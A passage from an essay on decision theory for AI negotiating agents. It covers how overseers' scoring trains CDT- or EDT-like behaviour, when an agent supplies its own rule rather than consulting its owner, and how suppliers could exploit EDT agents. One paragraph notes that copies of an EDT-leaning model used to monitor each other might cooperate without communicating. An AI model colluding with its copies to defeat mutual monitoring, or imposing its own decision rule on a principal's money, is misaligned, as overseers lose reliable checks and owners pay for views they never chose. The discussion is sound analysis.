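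Suppose the overseer sees only whether the agent asked, and has to estimate how much the firm saved. If she estimates as EDT does, she scores not asking at $3,000 and asking at $1,500, so the agent won't ask, whichever theory it uses. If she estimates as CDT does and thinks the discount had a 50% chance whether or not the agent asked, she scores not asking at $2,000 and asking at $2,500, so the agent asks. But if she sees the final bill, she can score the actual saving, and her theory no longer affects the score. The choice then depends on the agent's theory, and an EDT agent doesn't ask while a CDT agent does.

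Once the agent has moved, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees with an evidential theorist about how much money the move probably saved, because both treat it as evidence about the sealed price. If she uses that estimate as the agent's score, she trains the agent to behave as EDT recommends. To train the behaviour she thinks is right, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of the result. A developer who asks raters "how well did the agent do?" may therefore end up with a different agent than a developer who asks "what should it have done?", even if every rater is a committed causal theorist.

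### What a principal's choices do settle

An agent can learn some things about its principal that don't depend on her decision theory. The owner almost certainly prefers paying less for the same boxes, and this is enough to settle many negotiations. If the software were right only 55% of the time, CDT, EDT and FDT would all have the agent ask for delivery, because that is below the 56.25% threshold.

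The agent can also correct the owner's mistakes about causes. Suppose she tells it not to ask because "they'll only put the price up". The supplier has already sealed the price, and the agent can tell her so. If she then tells it to ask, her first instruction rested on a mistake. If she still doesn't want it to ask, she has some other reason, perhaps an evidential one or just a dislike of haggling, and the agent can follow her instruction without knowing which. The agent's move has the same effects under all three theories, so correcting her doesn't favour any of them.

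Her regard for promises is just as useful. If the agent had told the supplier, before the supplier sealed the price, that it wouldn't ask for free delivery, an owner who keeps her word would want the agent to keep its word too, even though this would cost her $500. About three quarters of promisers in the experiments kept their promises, so keeping a promise is a reasonable default when the agent knows nothing else about its principal. As with the printer's bonus, this doesn't settle what the agent should do about a forecast.

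None of this provides a general rule for unfamiliar cases. Suppose the owner decides that the agent shouldn't ask for delivery, and later it gets a letter demanding $1,000, like the one in XOR blackmail. She would want it to pay if she was following EDT, but to refuse if she was following FDT or was a causal theorist who just disliked haggling. Her decision about the delivery fits all three explanations, so the agent would have to ask again.

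### Supplying the missing rule, or asking

One reason to let the agent supply the rule is that it can't avoid having one. If it asks for delivery by default, it is behaving as CDT recommends, and its principal didn't choose that either. An agent with one considered rule at least treats similar cases alike, while a principal who answers each question separately may contradict herself from one week to the next. Recent models also know what each theory recommends better than nearly any principal does. And because the supplier's software forecasts the agent's behavior rather than the principal's, the agent may be better placed to judge how far its own reasoning determined the forecast.

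This side may also have a financial advantage. When many firms use the same model, each supplier can learn how that model negotiates. If it never asks for extras after a forecast, its users would get the $4,000 discount more often than the users of a model that always asks. A developer who chooses the model's rule in advance causally influences those forecasts, so even a causal decision theorist could approve of a rule against asking. Anthropic notes that other agents may find it easier to cooperate with a model that leans towards EDT. The same tendency could make it riskier to use copies of the model to monitor each other, because they might cooperate without communicating.

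An agent has reason to ask its principal, or to keep to ordinary conduct, because knowing what the theories recommend doesn't tell it which theory is right. A score of 98% on DTBench's factual questions doesn't make a model an authority on the benchmark's attitude questions. The model's attitude may come from its reading or from the structure of its training games, and Kimi's changed after 70 rounds. If the agent gives up $500 because of such an attitude, the firm pays for a philosophical view that its owner may never have heard of and might reject.

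A supplier could also exploit the rule. Suppose it has no forecasting software and always charges the ordinary price, but tells buyers that it forecasts their moves with 75% accuracy. An EDT agent that believes this claim with probability *t* thinks that not asking for free delivery raises its chance of the discount by 0.5*t*. That is worth $2,000 × *t*, so if *t* is above 0.25, the agent will give up the $500 and get nothing for it. In the paid experiments, roughly four in ten people gave up a dollar because of an invented AI forecast, so sellers might well try this on agents that had learned from people. An agent that asks for free delivery as usual can't lose money to this trick.

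If the forecasts are genuine, suppliers will learn that an agent behaving ordinarily always asks for extras, and they will seldom offer it the discount. Consulting the owner during the talks doesn't solve this, since by then the supplier has sealed its price and the theories disagree. It is better to consult her when she sets up the agent. If suppliers will later make their forecasts by studying the agent, her instruction helps to cause those forecasts, so CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend telling the agent not to ask for extras in deals like this one, provided that the supplier can show a record of genuine forecasts. She then only has to judge how far to trust that record, a kind of judgment she already makes about suppliers.
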